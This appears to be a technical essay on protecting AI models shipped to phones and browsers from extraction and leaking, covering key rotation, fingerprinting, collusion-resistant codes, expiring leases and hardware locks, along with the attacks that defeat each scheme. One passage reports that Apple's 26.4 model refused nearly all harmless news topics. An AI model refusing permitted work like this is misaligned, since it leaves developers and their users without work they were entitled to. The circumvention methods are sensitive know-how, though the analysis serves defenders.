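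An attacker can also download every encrypted version as it appears and keep them all. If somebody breaks the protection three years later and finds a key that opens the whole series, the attacker gets three years of models. To prevent this, each phone should delete the old version's key when it installs the new one, and the server should stop issuing that key. A break in the third year then exposes only the current version on any phone that has been updating.

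But the attacker can keep one phone from updating. That phone will still hold the old model file and its key, which the attacker can extract once someone learns how.

These two precautions matter for different reasons. Keeping old keys from opening new files preserves most of the model's commercial value, since paying customers want the current version. A saved file opened three years later is worth very little to a competitor, but it could still be useful to a criminal, especially if the maker had retired that version because its safeguards were weak.

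One recent system does make stolen pieces expire, but under conditions that a phone can't meet. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a model split among many participants, each of whom runs only a few consecutive layers. A thief could join repeatedly under different names and collect the pieces one at a time. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly alter their weights so that the changes cancel out. If one multiplies by a matrix *V* and the next by a matrix *U*, they choose a random invertible matrix *M* and replace *V* with *VM* and *U* with *M*<sup>−1</sup>*U*. The product (*VM*)(*M*<sup>−1</sup>*U*) is still *VU*, so the model's answers do not change. Both participants then delete *M*. A piece taken before several such changes no longer fits a neighbouring piece taken after them.

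The researchers applied 10,000 changes to two small language models with almost no effect on their output. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the models by 3%. In the attacks the researchers tried, retraining mismatched pieces to work together again took at least 60% as much text as training the model from scratch. On a phone, however, all the pieces are present at once and fit each other, so a copy taken at any moment is complete.

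### Small updates to a leaked base

A maker may want to send only what has changed, so that its customers don't have to download several gigabytes. One common technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter describes a change to the whole grid as the product of two narrow grids, each 4,096 numbers long and perhaps 16 wide. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original.

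Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* compares an adapter to a "diff", a programmer's list of the changes that turn one version of a file into the next. It gives the size of Apple's 2024 adapters as tens of megabytes each, compared with gigabytes for the base model.

This convenience also helps a thief. If version 2 is version 1 plus an adapter, someone who has copied version 1 needs only the adapter to have both. On the Mac that Simon examined, the adapter had 28.7 mebibytes of changeable weights and the expert file was 4.95 gigabytes. An attacker with the base model would already have more than 99% of the data. The maker can encrypt the adapter separately, but the phone must decrypt it to use it, and a small file is quick to copy and pass on.

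The maker can avoid this by changing the base model in every version, since an adapter trained for one base is of little use with another. Chrome's updates work this way, though for practical reasons. According to Google, every update is a full new download, because the weights can differ significantly between versions and calculating and applying the differences in such large files would be slow. A new base model also always needs new LoRA weights. A thief with last year's Gemini Nano therefore has to obtain this year's entire file.

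The thief may get some of the new model's benefit without having its file. Anyone with an updated phone can ask the new model thousands of questions and train the old copy on the answers. DeepSeek used this method to improve a smaller model from Alibaba with answers from its own large model. The retrained copy will probably fall short of the new version, but it narrows the maker's lead.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes nearly the reverse of an ordinary adapter. The maker uses a small set of the model's most influential weights as an access key. The rest of the model performs badly without them, so a thief who copied only that part would gain little. Every authorised update changes only the key weights, so the maker can improve the model without issuing new keys for all of it. However, the design depends on the access key being stored safely, and the paper's analysis leaves out attackers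 who exploit what they know about how the maker chose those weights. On a customer's phone, the key has to be present whenever the model runs, so the phone's owner would try to copy it too.

Sometimes the base model isn't secret. Google announced in 2026 that its open-weight model Gemma 4 would be the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, the next model for Android phones. Google promised further performance optimisations in the Nano version. Those may be worth protecting, but a leak of the finished model would add much less to what is already public than its file size suggests.

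### Devices that stay behind

A maker rarely gets every device onto the new version. Some owners ignore updates, and some phones are offline or too old to run the new model. In April 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini Nano 4 would launch on new flagship Android devices later that year, which leaves other phones on earlier versions for now.

Old devices do not endanger the new model if the maker never sends it to them. But if the maker sends it to a device that can run it and whose protection attackers have already broken, the attackers will extract it there, however well newer phones protect it. The maker could exclude a single known leaker's phone, but withholding the model from a whole product line would penalise blameless owners, as it would with disc players.

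Cutting these owners off would at least do less harm than it did with films, because their old model would keep working. People with an older phone would still get their messages summarised, though perhaps less well.

The maker then has to support several versions at once. Google (2025) says it tests the ready-made AI functions it offers to Android apps, such as summarising text, in each supported language, using human raters, statistical measures and other language models. When the results show that a function needs an adapter, Google trains one for it, so that quality stays acceptable whichever version of Gemini Nano the phone has.

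### How Apple and Google replace their models

Apple changes its on-device language model through operating system updates. *Foundation Models updates*, Apple's list of changes for developers, lists a new model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and another with iOS 27 in June. If Apple released a new model every four months and each took one month to extract, the newest version would be exclusive for a quarter of the time. Apple promotes both models as better at following instructions and doesn't present the changes as a defence against copying.

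Each new version of the model can break apps that worked with the old one. An app sends the model a prompt, which is a written instruction, and a new model may respond differently to the same words. Apple therefore tells developers to retest all their prompts. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests keeping a separate prompt for each version and choosing between them by checking which operating system the phone has. It also advises recording the old model's answers before the change, since developers generally won't be able to run the two versions side by side afterward.

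The 26.4 update caused trouble for at least two developers. In the Apple forum thread *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, one of them reported that an app for exploring news topics had run well on 26.3, but the new model refused nearly everything, including "MIT Innovation". The app was already on sale and its users were unhappy. Another developer saw the same behaviour and switched the affected features to a custom Core ML model. Apple had promised fewer refusals of harmless requests in its release notes for 26.4. Two complaints aren't enough to show how common the problem was, but neither developer could go back to the model that had worked.

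Replacing the model caused more trouble for adapters, which Apple let developers train from 2025 to specialise its model for their apps. *Foundation Models Custom Adapters*, a developer's guide, quotes Apple's warning that each adapter works with only one version of the model and that an app without a matching adapter will produce an error. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* says each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes and recommends at least 5,000 examples for teaching a complex task. A developer whose customers had different versions of the operating system might need to train several adapters and keep them all on a server.

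In May 2026, the guide still quoted Apple's promise of new training tools with every change of model. As iOS 27 approached, a developer asked about the tools in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, and Apple replied that it would no longer support adapters. Simon found that Apple had kept adapters for its own features, and guesses that Apple retrains them with each new operating system, while an outside developer's adapter would have broken at every update.

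Apple's decision also meant that developers could no longer download each new base model, whether or not Apple intended this. The training tools had included a copy of the base model that ran on a Mac or a Linux computer. Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms could download it, so nobody needed to extract that generation of the model from a phone. The last release of the tools doesn't work with iOS 27, so a thief who wants the current model has to take it from a device.

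Google gives Chrome's users and developers even less control over versions. Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, asked whether he could choose which version of the model to use, as he could with a five-year-old software library that still ran on his teaching site. Thomas Steiner of Google replied that there was no way to keep using an older one. Websites can't detect which version they are using, though a person can look it up on an internal browser page.

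Chrome checks for a new model when it starts and for new LoRA weights every day. It keeps using the old model while the new one downloads, then switches without a restart. This is close to ideal for version rotation, because Google can move most connected computers to a new version quickly and without asking anyone.

Chrome may also delete the model to free up space, even while a website is using it. 9to5Google (2026) relayed advice that someone who deletes the file by hand should also turn off a setting, or Chrome will download it again. Google's *Inform users of model download* shows developers how to send requests to a model in the cloud until the download finishes. This keeps the website working but sends the user's text off the computer, so an app that promises to process everything locally has to wait for the download.

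Both companies could use their existing systems to replace their models more often. With monthly versions of a 4-gigabyte model like Chrome's, each computer would download 48 gigabytes a year, and every developer would have to test their prompts 12 times a year.

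## Tracing a leaked copy to a device

New keys for each version don't keep out the person who leaked the last one, because that person's phone receives the new version too. To exclude the leaker, the maker has to know which phone the leaked copy came from. AACS LA had the same problem with film players. It could revoke any player whose keys it knew had leaked, but a decrypted film normally looks the same whichever player produced it.

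### Films that differ from player to player

The simplest remedy, having each player stamp its own number into the picture, fails. *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, a paper on the kind of tracing AACS uses, explains that a pirated copy usually comes from a player that someone has tampered with, and a tampered player can't be relied on to add the stamp.

AACS therefore lets the studio put the differences on the disc. At certain points in the film, the disc holds several versions of the same scene. According to the CCC slides, the versions might differ only by a twinkle in a character's eye or a slightly different camera angle, and the differences survive re-encoding. Each player's sequence keys unlock one version at each point, so different players show different combinations of versions.

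If two billion players were spread evenly over the 1,024 variants mentioned in the slides, one pirated film would narrow the source to about two million players. If the next film sorted the players differently and the same player leaked it, about 2,000 would remain. A third film would leave about two, and a fourth would usually identify the player.

AACS LA was slow to use sequence keys. In February 2007, the blog Freedom to Tinker reported that it had not yet found any discs with them. AACS LA did have a cruder way to narrow down the source of a leak, because every disc listed the same 512 processing keys and each player could compute exactly one of them. The processing key that Arnezami published that month therefore narrowed the source to about 0.2% of all possible players. One of the blog's readers reported that AACS divides its players among 512 separate trees. If each disc had used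 a different set of keys, Arnezami would have had to publish many keys.

The blog called this neglect a mystery. Its readers suggested that the production process was still immature, or that nobody needed tracing when all the hackers were using the same two computer programs. The second explanation was reasonable in February, but tracing would have been useful in May, when SlySoft switched to a key from a player that nobody outside the company could identify.

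### Testing a pirate's decoder

An attacker can also keep the keys secret and offer decryption as a service. Freedom to Tinker imagined a website where people upload a disc's header, which contains its key data, and get back the title key. AACS LA could upload phony headers that only about half of the suspected players can read, and repeat this with the remaining suspects until it finds the site's player. A reader proposed the same repeated halving for SlySoft's program. It would be cheaper with a website because, as the blog noted, AACS LA would need only the header and wouldn't have to press a disc.

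The attacker can avoid the test by publishing less. Someone who posts title keys only for discs they have bought never handles a phony header. Without sequence keys, a title key is the same whichever player extracted it. If the discs carry variants, posting slowly gives AACS LA fewer films to compare.

Sequence keys depend on a series of leaks, which film pirates supply because they want every new release. Someone who steals an AI model may leak it only once, so a single copy has to contain enough information to identify the phone it came from.

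### Marks in the weights

A maker could give each phone a copy of the model with a different mark, or fingerprint, in its weights. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) describe a system for this, PPMoE, in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. It works on language models with a mixture-of-experts design, which Apple's larger phone model also uses.

Each customer gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The maker trains 64 small adapters once, one for each value at each position. To make a customer's copy, it adds the 16 adapters that match the customer's code to the model's attention weights, which relate each word to the words before it. The experts are identical in every copy.

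If a copy leaks, the maker subtracts its own unmarked weights, *W*, from the leaked ones and looks for the numbers *β<sub>i</sub>* that best satisfy

*W*<sub>leaked</sub> − *W* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>64</sub>*U*<sub>64</sub>

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the change that adapter *i* makes. In unaltered copies, *β* came out above 0.9998 for the adapters that were present and at about 0.0001 for the rest. The researchers made 50 marked copies of each of five models and read every code correctly. They also identified the right customer every time in trials with up to 10,000 customers.

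The adapters make the model choose particular experts when it receives secret prompts, and this slightly changes its answers. The maker can therefore test an online service without seeing its weights. Text answers alone were enough to recover the full code in 234 of 240 trials.

The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average. The paper calls the loss negligible, but the results varied. On reading comprehension, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, while Qwen3 rose from 63.8% to 67.3%. Any real loss would affect every honest customer, though the marks are only needed to catch a few leakers.

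The marks were hard to remove by ordinary means. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, at least 98% of the symbols were still readable. Two common compression methods left the whole code readable in the weights even at two bits per number, a level that made the models useless. *LineageMark* (2026), a different method, did slightly worse. Its marks survived 8-bit compression intact, and more than 90% of each was readable at 4 bits. *SEAL* (2025) reports errors in about 1% of a mark's bits after several kinds of attempted removal.

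These results come from the methods' own designers, and outsiders may find better attacks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) presents attacks designed around the weaknesses of existing schemes. They defeated most of the schemes almost every time, with little damage to the models. Liu and colleagues did test an attack aimed at their own system, removing the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers. After that, only 69–77% of the symbols could be read from the choice of experts, but the full code could still be read from the weights.

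A model can be marked without changing its answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes rearranging the model's internal units so that their arrangement encodes the customer's identity. However, a thief can rearrange them again, also without changing the answers. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a mark for models on customers' devices, criticises an earlier scheme because its identities are easy to erase.

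PPMoE also requires the maker to keep the unmarked model secret, because a thief who had it could find the marks by the same subtraction. That could be a problem for Gemini Nano 4, which Google is basing on a model it has published, unless the finished weights differ substantially from the public ones.

### Marks in the answers

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put the mark entirely in the model's answers. They train each copy to give unusual answers to a secret set of prompts that look like ordinary questions. To choose an answer, they list the possible next words from most to least likely, skip those that make up the first 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. The answer is sensible, but an unmarked model would seldom give it.

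They added 24,576 of these pairs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant drop in its test scores. A model that had learned 1,024 pairs still gave 77% of the secret answers after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and one that had learned 8,192 still gave over 60%. The maker needs many pairs because a service's operators can block a prompt once they learn that it exposed them, so the researchers assume that each pair works only once.

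THEMIS, the tool that Huang and colleagues built in 2025, does something similar for image-recognition models in finished Android apps. An app store would run it before publishing the app. THEMIS adds a small pattern to some sample images and changes one of the model's final layers so that it gives those images a chosen wrong label. It does this without training. It swaps the scores of the right and wrong labels in the layer's output to get a target *T*, then calculates new weights

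*W*′ = *X*<sup>+</sup>(*T* − *b*)

where *X* is the layer's input for the marked images, *b* is a constant the layer adds, and *X*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *X*, which gives the closest fit if no exact solution exists.

Huang and colleagues marked the models in 327 of 403 apps. In laboratory tests with plenty of suitable images, the mark worked 93–99% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they had only synthetic images, it worked 80–90% of the time and reduced accuracy by 4 to 13 points. They didn't test fine-tuning or pruning, arguing that models in apps are read-only. This is unconvincing because THEMIS itself makes them writable.

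THEMIS puts the same mark in every customer's copy of an app, so the mark can show that a rival's app contains a stolen model, but not whose phone the model came from.

### When several people compare copies

Fingerprints have to differ from copy to copy, so anyone with two copies can compare them and see where the marks are. They can then blur the marks, for example by averaging the two sets of weights.

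In the 1990s the cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes to withstand this. They assumed that colluders can find a mark only where their copies differ. Their simplest code, for four copies, has three blocks:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Copy 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Copy 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| Copy 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

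The maker scatters the marks of each block at random through the file. If the owners of copies 1 and 3 compare them, they find differences throughout blocks 1 and 2. They can't tell which marks belong to which block without copy 2, the only copy whose marks in block 1 differ from those in block 2. Whatever they do will affect both blocks about equally, so the maker will find no evidence against copy 2. The owners can't see the marks in block 3, because their copies agree there. If they change half of the visible marks to 0s, the sudden change between blocks 2 and 3 identifies copy 3, and the remaining 1s in block 1 identify copy 1.

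This protection requires many marks. Each block must be long enough that an innocent customer is unlikely to look guilty by chance, and the simple code needs almost as many blocks as there are customers. Boneh and Shaw therefore also built codes that resist only a set number of colluders, *c*. The length of these codes grows slowly with the number of customers but roughly as *c*<sup>4</sup>. Gábor Tardos later reduced this to *c*<sup>2</sup>, so resisting twice as many colluders takes about four times as many marks. The CCC slides suggested that for AACS, resisting many more than ten colluders might be impractical, and warned that a larger group could frame innocent users.

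PPMoE uses codes of Tardos's type. When colluders average their weights, the maker can still measure what fraction of the group had each symbol. Liu and colleagues report the largest groups in which they could name every member:

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 symbols, 4 values each (64 adapters) | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 symbols, 4 values each (128 adapters) | 64 | 16 | 8 |
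| 12 symbols, 16 values each (192 adapters) | 64 | 50 | 20 |

The paper also reports naming at least one member of a group of 100, but that was among 100 customers, so everyone was guilty.

Tracing is much harder with phones. Suppose a maker gives the 16-symbol code to 100 million phones and somebody averages the models from three of them. The "colluders" could be one person who has bought three phones. At each position, the three symbols can combine in 20 ways, so the maker can distinguish at most 20<sup>16</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, different averages. But there are about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible groups of three phones, so many groups must give identical results, and the maker would need a longer code.

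Secret prompts have a similar weakness, because a service that runs several copies side by side can refuse to answer whenever they disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each prompt to a random selection of copies, so that any small group shares some prompts and gives the same answers to them. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, they needed about 500 prompts per copy for nearly perfect detection. The total number of prompts their proof requires grows as 2<sup>*K*</sup>*K*<sup>*K*+1</sup> for *K* colluders, which is about 25 times as many for four as for three. They expect groups to stay small because running *K* models costs *K* times as much. Colluders can avoid that expense by averaging the weights into a single model.

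### A different file for every phone

Liu and colleagues assembled each copy in 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer, depending on the model. At that speed, 700 to 3,700 such computers could make 100 million copies in a day.

Delivering them is harder. A company normally keeps copies of a popular file on many servers near its customers. If every customer needs a different 4-gigabyte file, 100 million phones require 400 million gigabytes of distinct data, which the company must either store or generate on request. PPMoE could reduce this because the experts are the same for everyone. In the Apple model that Simon measured, the experts made up almost 90% of the data, so perhaps only the remaining tenth would have to be personal. The maker would have to add the adapters to the attention weights before sending the weights, because a thief could leave out adapters that were sent separately.

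### What a maker can do with a name

Tracing works best when the maker has few customers and knows who they are. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a watermarked copy from an early customer, with which Mistral presumably had a contract. Liu and colleagues expect a maker to obtain a suspicious model, for example through a court order, and use the mark as evidence of who leaked it. The maker would also need reliable records of which copy it sent to whom, because it holds all the adapters and could have made an incriminating copy itself.

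*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a financial deterrent. A company that hosts a model leaves a deposit and must report each use. Inspectors send it secret prompts disguised as ordinary requests, and the company loses money if it answers one without reporting it. If the company hides a fraction *α* of its use, its chance of passing *n* tests is (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A company that hides 10% would have about a 1% chance of passing 44 tests.

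A phone's owner leaves no such deposit, and a fraudster who runs a model at home won't let an inspector prompt it. If the copy does turn up, its mark identifies a phone, which may be stolen or second-hand. The CCC slides describe the same limit in AACS, which could trace hackers only if their purchases were identifiable.

The maker can stop sending new versions to that phone without affecting other customers, though the copy that has already leaked will keep working. Cutting off the phone protects the next release if the leaker has only one phone or has tied every phone to the same account. But someone who expects to be traced can buy another with cash and register it under a false name.

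## Models that expire

Tracing fails if the maker can't find the person who leaked the model. If every copy of the model stopped working on a set date, the maker wouldn't need to find that person, because the leaked copy would stop working too.

People use the word "expiry" for four things. A program can check the date before it runs the model. A device can hold the decryption key on a lease and erase it when the lease ends. The maker can alter the weights so that they work well only with a secret key or on approved hardware. Finally, every model loses value as its knowledge and the interfaces it was trained to use become outdated. This ageing is the only one of the four that is certain to affect a stolen copy, but the maker can't choose the date.

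### A date check in the program

The simplest method adds a line to the app that stops it from loading the model after, say, 31 March. Cheng and colleagues explain that anyone who can read the program can find a permission check of this kind, remove it and recover the original model. Someone who has taken the weights doesn't need to do that, because the check is in the app.

Instead of altering the program, an owner can change the phone's date. Google offered Android apps a more reliable clock in 2025 for this reason. Fapohunda and Boullanger (2025) explain in *TrustedTime API* that the service periodically fetches the time from Google's servers and estimates how far the phone's own clock has drifted since. It gives no time if the phone hasn't been online since it was last switched on. Google's sample code then falls back on the phone's own clock, with a comment warning that this may not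 suit every app. If an app used this code, an owner could restart the phone in flight mode and set any date they liked.

A signed message from a time server proves only that the date is no earlier than when it was signed, so an owner could save one from 5 March and present it again in June. The device can prevent this by sending a new random number with each request and accepting only a signed reply that includes it. But if this check runs in ordinary software, the owner can remove it.

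The check therefore has to run in hardware that the owner can't alter. Android lets a program attach an expiry date to a key, but the Android Open Source Project says secure hardware is unlikely to enforce it, because the time comes from the non-secure part of the phone. Ordinary Android software enforces the date instead. Some phones also have StrongBox, a separate security chip. The project requires this chip to have its own clock, accurate to within about 10%, that the main processor can't manipulate. With that error, a 30-day lease might last 27 to 33 days, which would be accurate enough for most models.

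### How an offline film rental ends

Film services have long needed rented films to play offline, such as on a plane, and to stop playing when the rental ends. PlayReady, Microsoft's protection system, does this with a licence, a small file that contains the film's decryption key and the rules for using it. In Microsoft's *Scenario*, a customer rents a film at 8 p.m. on 5 January 2018. The licence starts at 7:55 p.m., to allow for small differences between clocks, and ends a month later or 48 hours after the customer first presses play, whichever comes first.

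The device must enforce these times without a connection, so it needs a trusted clock. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* describes two kinds. A secure clock is built into the hardware, resists tampering and takes its time from an approved server. An anti-rollback clock can take its time from anywhere, but the player periodically checks that it has moved forwards. Microsoft requires players to have at least one of these clocks to handle time-limited licences.

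Customers can get around an anti-rollback clock by saving a copy of all the player's stored licence data, then later restoring it and setting the clock back. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends a start date on every licence to make this less useful. Suppose a customer rents one film in August and another in September, then copies the stored data. If both licences have only end dates, the customer can set the clock back to August, restore the copy and watch both films. With start dates, the September film won't play while the clock is set to August, so the customer needs a separate copy of the data for each period.

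That is a nuisance for someone with hundreds of films, but someone who wants to keep one AI model needs only one copy. For models, a secure hardware clock matters much more than a start date, because restoring old files doesn't change the clock.

According to Microsoft, a film and its expired PlayReady licence may both stay on the device, and the player just won't use them. A draft from W3C (2016), the web's main standards body, is stricter about streaming. It requires that when a viewing session closes, players destroy any key they haven't explicitly stored. In *Encrypted Media Extensions*, a proposal from Netflix, Watson wanted devices to send the service secure proof that they had deleted a key, partly for offline rentals. Such a proof can show that approved software deleted its own copy of the key, but can't rule out that somebody copied the key first.

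Renewing a licence takes little data. A subscription service can give each film its own licence with no expiry date and make all of them depend on a single root licence, which it replaces every month. One small message then renews the whole catalogue. A model's maker could renew a lease in the same way, without resending the several-gigabyte model.

Much of what a leased model would need already exists. FairPlay, which encrypts outside developers' models on iPhones, also supports stored keys for offline viewing and expiring keys for film rentals, according to Apple. PlayReady once had a right that let a device decrypt and run protected applications, but Microsoft's *License and Policies* says versions 3.0 and later no longer support it.

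### A 30-day lease on a model

Suppose a phone downloads an encrypted model and receives a key that is valid for 30 days. Each time an app loads the model, the secure part of the phone checks its clock and decrypts the weights if the key is still valid. On day 30 it erases the key. The encrypted file stays on the phone, but the customer can no longer use the model unless the maker renews access.

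Suppose somebody copies the decrypted weights out of another phone's memory on day 3. That phone also erases its key on day 30, but the copy doesn't need the key, so it still works the same on day 300.

The lease does help against an attacker who keeps a phone from updating and waits for someone to discover how to extract the model. If the discovery comes on day 40, the phone no longer has the key, provided it erased the key when the lease expired. If the phone only blocks use of an expired key, the new method might still extract that key. The attacker could also switch the phone off on day 29, so that it can't erase the key, and try to read the key from storage later. Or the attacker could keep renewing the lease as an ordinary customer until someone finds a method.

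A lease also lets the maker withdraw a model from customers who would never extract it, even if their phones are offline. If the maker discovers that a version gives dangerous advice, it can stop renewing that version. The last leases will then run out within 30 days, which prevents these customers from misusing the model.

A shorter lease lets the maker withdraw a faulty model sooner but requires phones to go online more often. If phones start trying to renew a 30-day lease on day 20, a server fault would have to last ten days before customers noticed. An app that loaded the model on day 29 might keep using it after the lease ended, for as long as the phone stayed on. PlayReady has a separate setting, real-time expiration, that stops a film partway through, and a leased model would need something similar.

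### Weights that need a key

Ordinary encryption protects the model only until the phone decrypts it. Some researchers have tried to build the key into the model's calculations, so that the stored weights produce poor answers without the key.

In 2020 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one such design, the Hardware Protected Neural Network. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues discuss it as a forerunner of their own work in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The secret key assigns a 0 or a 1 to each unit, and a trusted chip reverses the sign of the sum in every unit assigned a 1. With that function, a unit with a sum of 3 would normally output 3, but after the reversal it outputs 0. The maker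 trains the network with the reversals in place, so the weights give good answers only on a chip that applies the same ones.

With the right key, the protected networks were as accurate as ordinary ones on small image-recognition tests. A wrong key reduced their accuracy by 70–80%. But retraining with a small fraction of the original data restored most of the lost accuracy, and a thief who knows the key can remove the lock without any retraining. Reversing the sign of a sum has the same effect as reversing the sign of every weight that goes into it, so the thief can change the weights once and save an ordinary model.

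Such a lock has no built-in expiry date. The model expires only if the chip erases the key on time, so the maker is again relying on a lease.

### Tying a model to hardware

Clifford and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge and Imperial College London, proposed locking models to particular hardware. Their "soft" locks make a model slow or inaccurate on other machines. Engineers often shrink a model before running it, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each number with fewer bits (quantization), and chips differ in which of these formats they handle efficiently. A soft lock trains the model to work in an authorised format, *a*, and to fail in an unauthorised one, *u*, by minimising

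*L*(*f<sub>a</sub>*(*x*), *y*) + *λ*(*ε* − *L*(*f<sub>u</sub>*(*x*), *y*))<sup>2</sup>

Here *L* measures the model's error on an example *x* with the correct answer *y*. The first part rewards accuracy in the authorised format. The second pushes the error in the unauthorised format towards a high target, *ε*, and *λ* sets the weight of this part.

| Model and task | Unauthorised change | Accuracy in authorised format | Accuracy after the change |
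|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, sorting pictures into 10 categories | Half the weights set to zero | 94% | 10% |
| BERT, judging film reviews positive or negative | Half the weights set to zero | 92% | 49% |
| ResNet18, recognising images | 32-bit numbers to 8-bit | 90% | 25% |
| ResNet18, recognising images | One 8-bit format to another | 47% | 41% |

In the first two rows, the locked model does no better than guessing after the change. In the last row, the lock failed and also reduced the model's accuracy in the authorised format to 41 percentage points below the original's.

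A thief can avoid the damage by imitating the authorised format in software. Clifford and colleagues found that this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, a small slowdown for someone who has copied a phone's model onto a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. A thief can also retrain the model. After about five passes through the training data, image models locked against 50% pruning had recovered most of their accuracy, although those locked against 5% or 25% pruning did not fully recover. In some cases, just adding random noise to the weights removed much of the lock's effect.

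The "hard" locks encrypt or shuffle the weights using a fingerprint of the hardware as the key. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to do a long series of additions. This number has at most 20 bits, so a thief can try all of the roughly one million possibilities, but must recognise the right one. Normally this is easy, because real weights cluster around zero while wrongly decrypted ones are spread evenly. The researchers therefore transform the weights before encryption so that even a wrong key produces numbers that look like real weights. The thief must then run the model after each guess to see whether it works.

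In a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues reported that each guess for a small image model takes 1.3 seconds with this method and 2.7 seconds with shuffling. At those speeds, one computer could try every 20-bit fingerprint in 16 or 33 days, and a hundred computers could do it in less than eight hours. A larger model would take longer to test. The thief could also buy a graphics card from the same family, since those cards all give the same fingerprint.

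A stronger fingerprint is the pattern of 0s and 1s that appears in a chip's memory when the chip is switched on, which varies from chip to chip. It can supply more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but according to the poster, the necessary firmware support is missing.

Even that wouldn't keep out a phone's owner, who has the hardware with the right fingerprint and can look for the restored weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief has the stored weights but not the authorised hardware, so their locks are useful against someone who steals a file from a download server. They state that the locks aren't designed for attackers with physical access to the hardware, and that none of their methods provides security on its own.

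### Programs that run only once

A user can get around any software-only method by returning the computer to an earlier state. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in a blog post, *One-Time Programs* (2022), that if a program is supposed to run only once, its user can wipe the machine, or restore a saved copy of its whole state, and run the program again. The program cannot detect that it has run before. A user can just as easily return a program meant to stop on day 30 to its state on day 3.

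In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed that very simple trusted hardware is enough to prevent this. Their device stores two secret keys. The user sends it a 0 or a 1, and it releases the matching key and destroys itself, so nobody can get the other one.

To protect a program, its author writes it as a circuit of simple logic gates and generates two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. The author encrypts every gate so that someone with one key for each incoming wire can recover exactly one key for the outgoing wire. The user receives the encrypted circuit and one memory device for each bit of input. When the user chooses an input, each device releases the key for its bit and destroys the other. The user can then work through the circuit to the answer. Trying a different input would require the destroyed keys. The author can allow a fixed number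 of runs by supplying more copies.

Green wrote in 2022 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever built these devices for real use. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, builds a substitute from the counter lockbox, a feature of existing phones that erases the phone's key after too many wrong passcodes. Suppose the program's author sets up two lockboxes that each allow one attempt. One holds the first key under the passcode 0, the other holds the second key under the passcode 1, and the user doesn't know which is which. An honest user who wants the first key enters 0 in both boxes, which opens one and erases the other. A cheating user enters 0 in one box and, if it opens, enters 1 in the other and gets both keys. This succeeds half the time, so the real design needs many more lockboxes.

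*One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) instead ran one-time programs in trusted execution environments on ordinary devices, using a genetic test as the example.

An encrypted circuit for a language model would be far too large to use. Apple's smaller phone model has 3 billion parameters and performs roughly that many multiplications for each token, or piece of a word, it generates. If each multiplication needs 100 gates and each encrypted gate takes 32 bytes, a one-time version would take about 10 terabytes per token. These are rough assumptions, but even a circuit a thousand times smaller would be impractical, because the phone would need a new one for every token.

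### Information that can't be copied

The alternative to trusted hardware is quantum information. Under quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and in 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using this to protect software. In quantum copy-protection, the customer receives a quantum state that can run the program on any input. The customer can give the state away, but can't turn it into two states that both run the program.

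No such scheme can protect a program that people can work out from its answers. Suppose a program computes *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are secret. A customer can enter 0 to learn *b*, then enter 1 to get *a* + *b* and subtract to find *a*. The customer can then write an ordinary program that does the same thing and copy it freely, even if the quantum state itself can't be copied.

AI models are partly learnable in this sense, because someone can train a second model on the first one's answers. Cheng and colleagues give a bound for a simplified case. If *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, a thief can, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, build a copy whose average squared error is at most *ε* from a number of randomly chosen answers proportional to (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*<sup>2</sup>. Halving *ε* roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Copying a complex model could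 require a very large number, but the owner of an offline phone can keep querying it, and an imperfect copy may be good enough.

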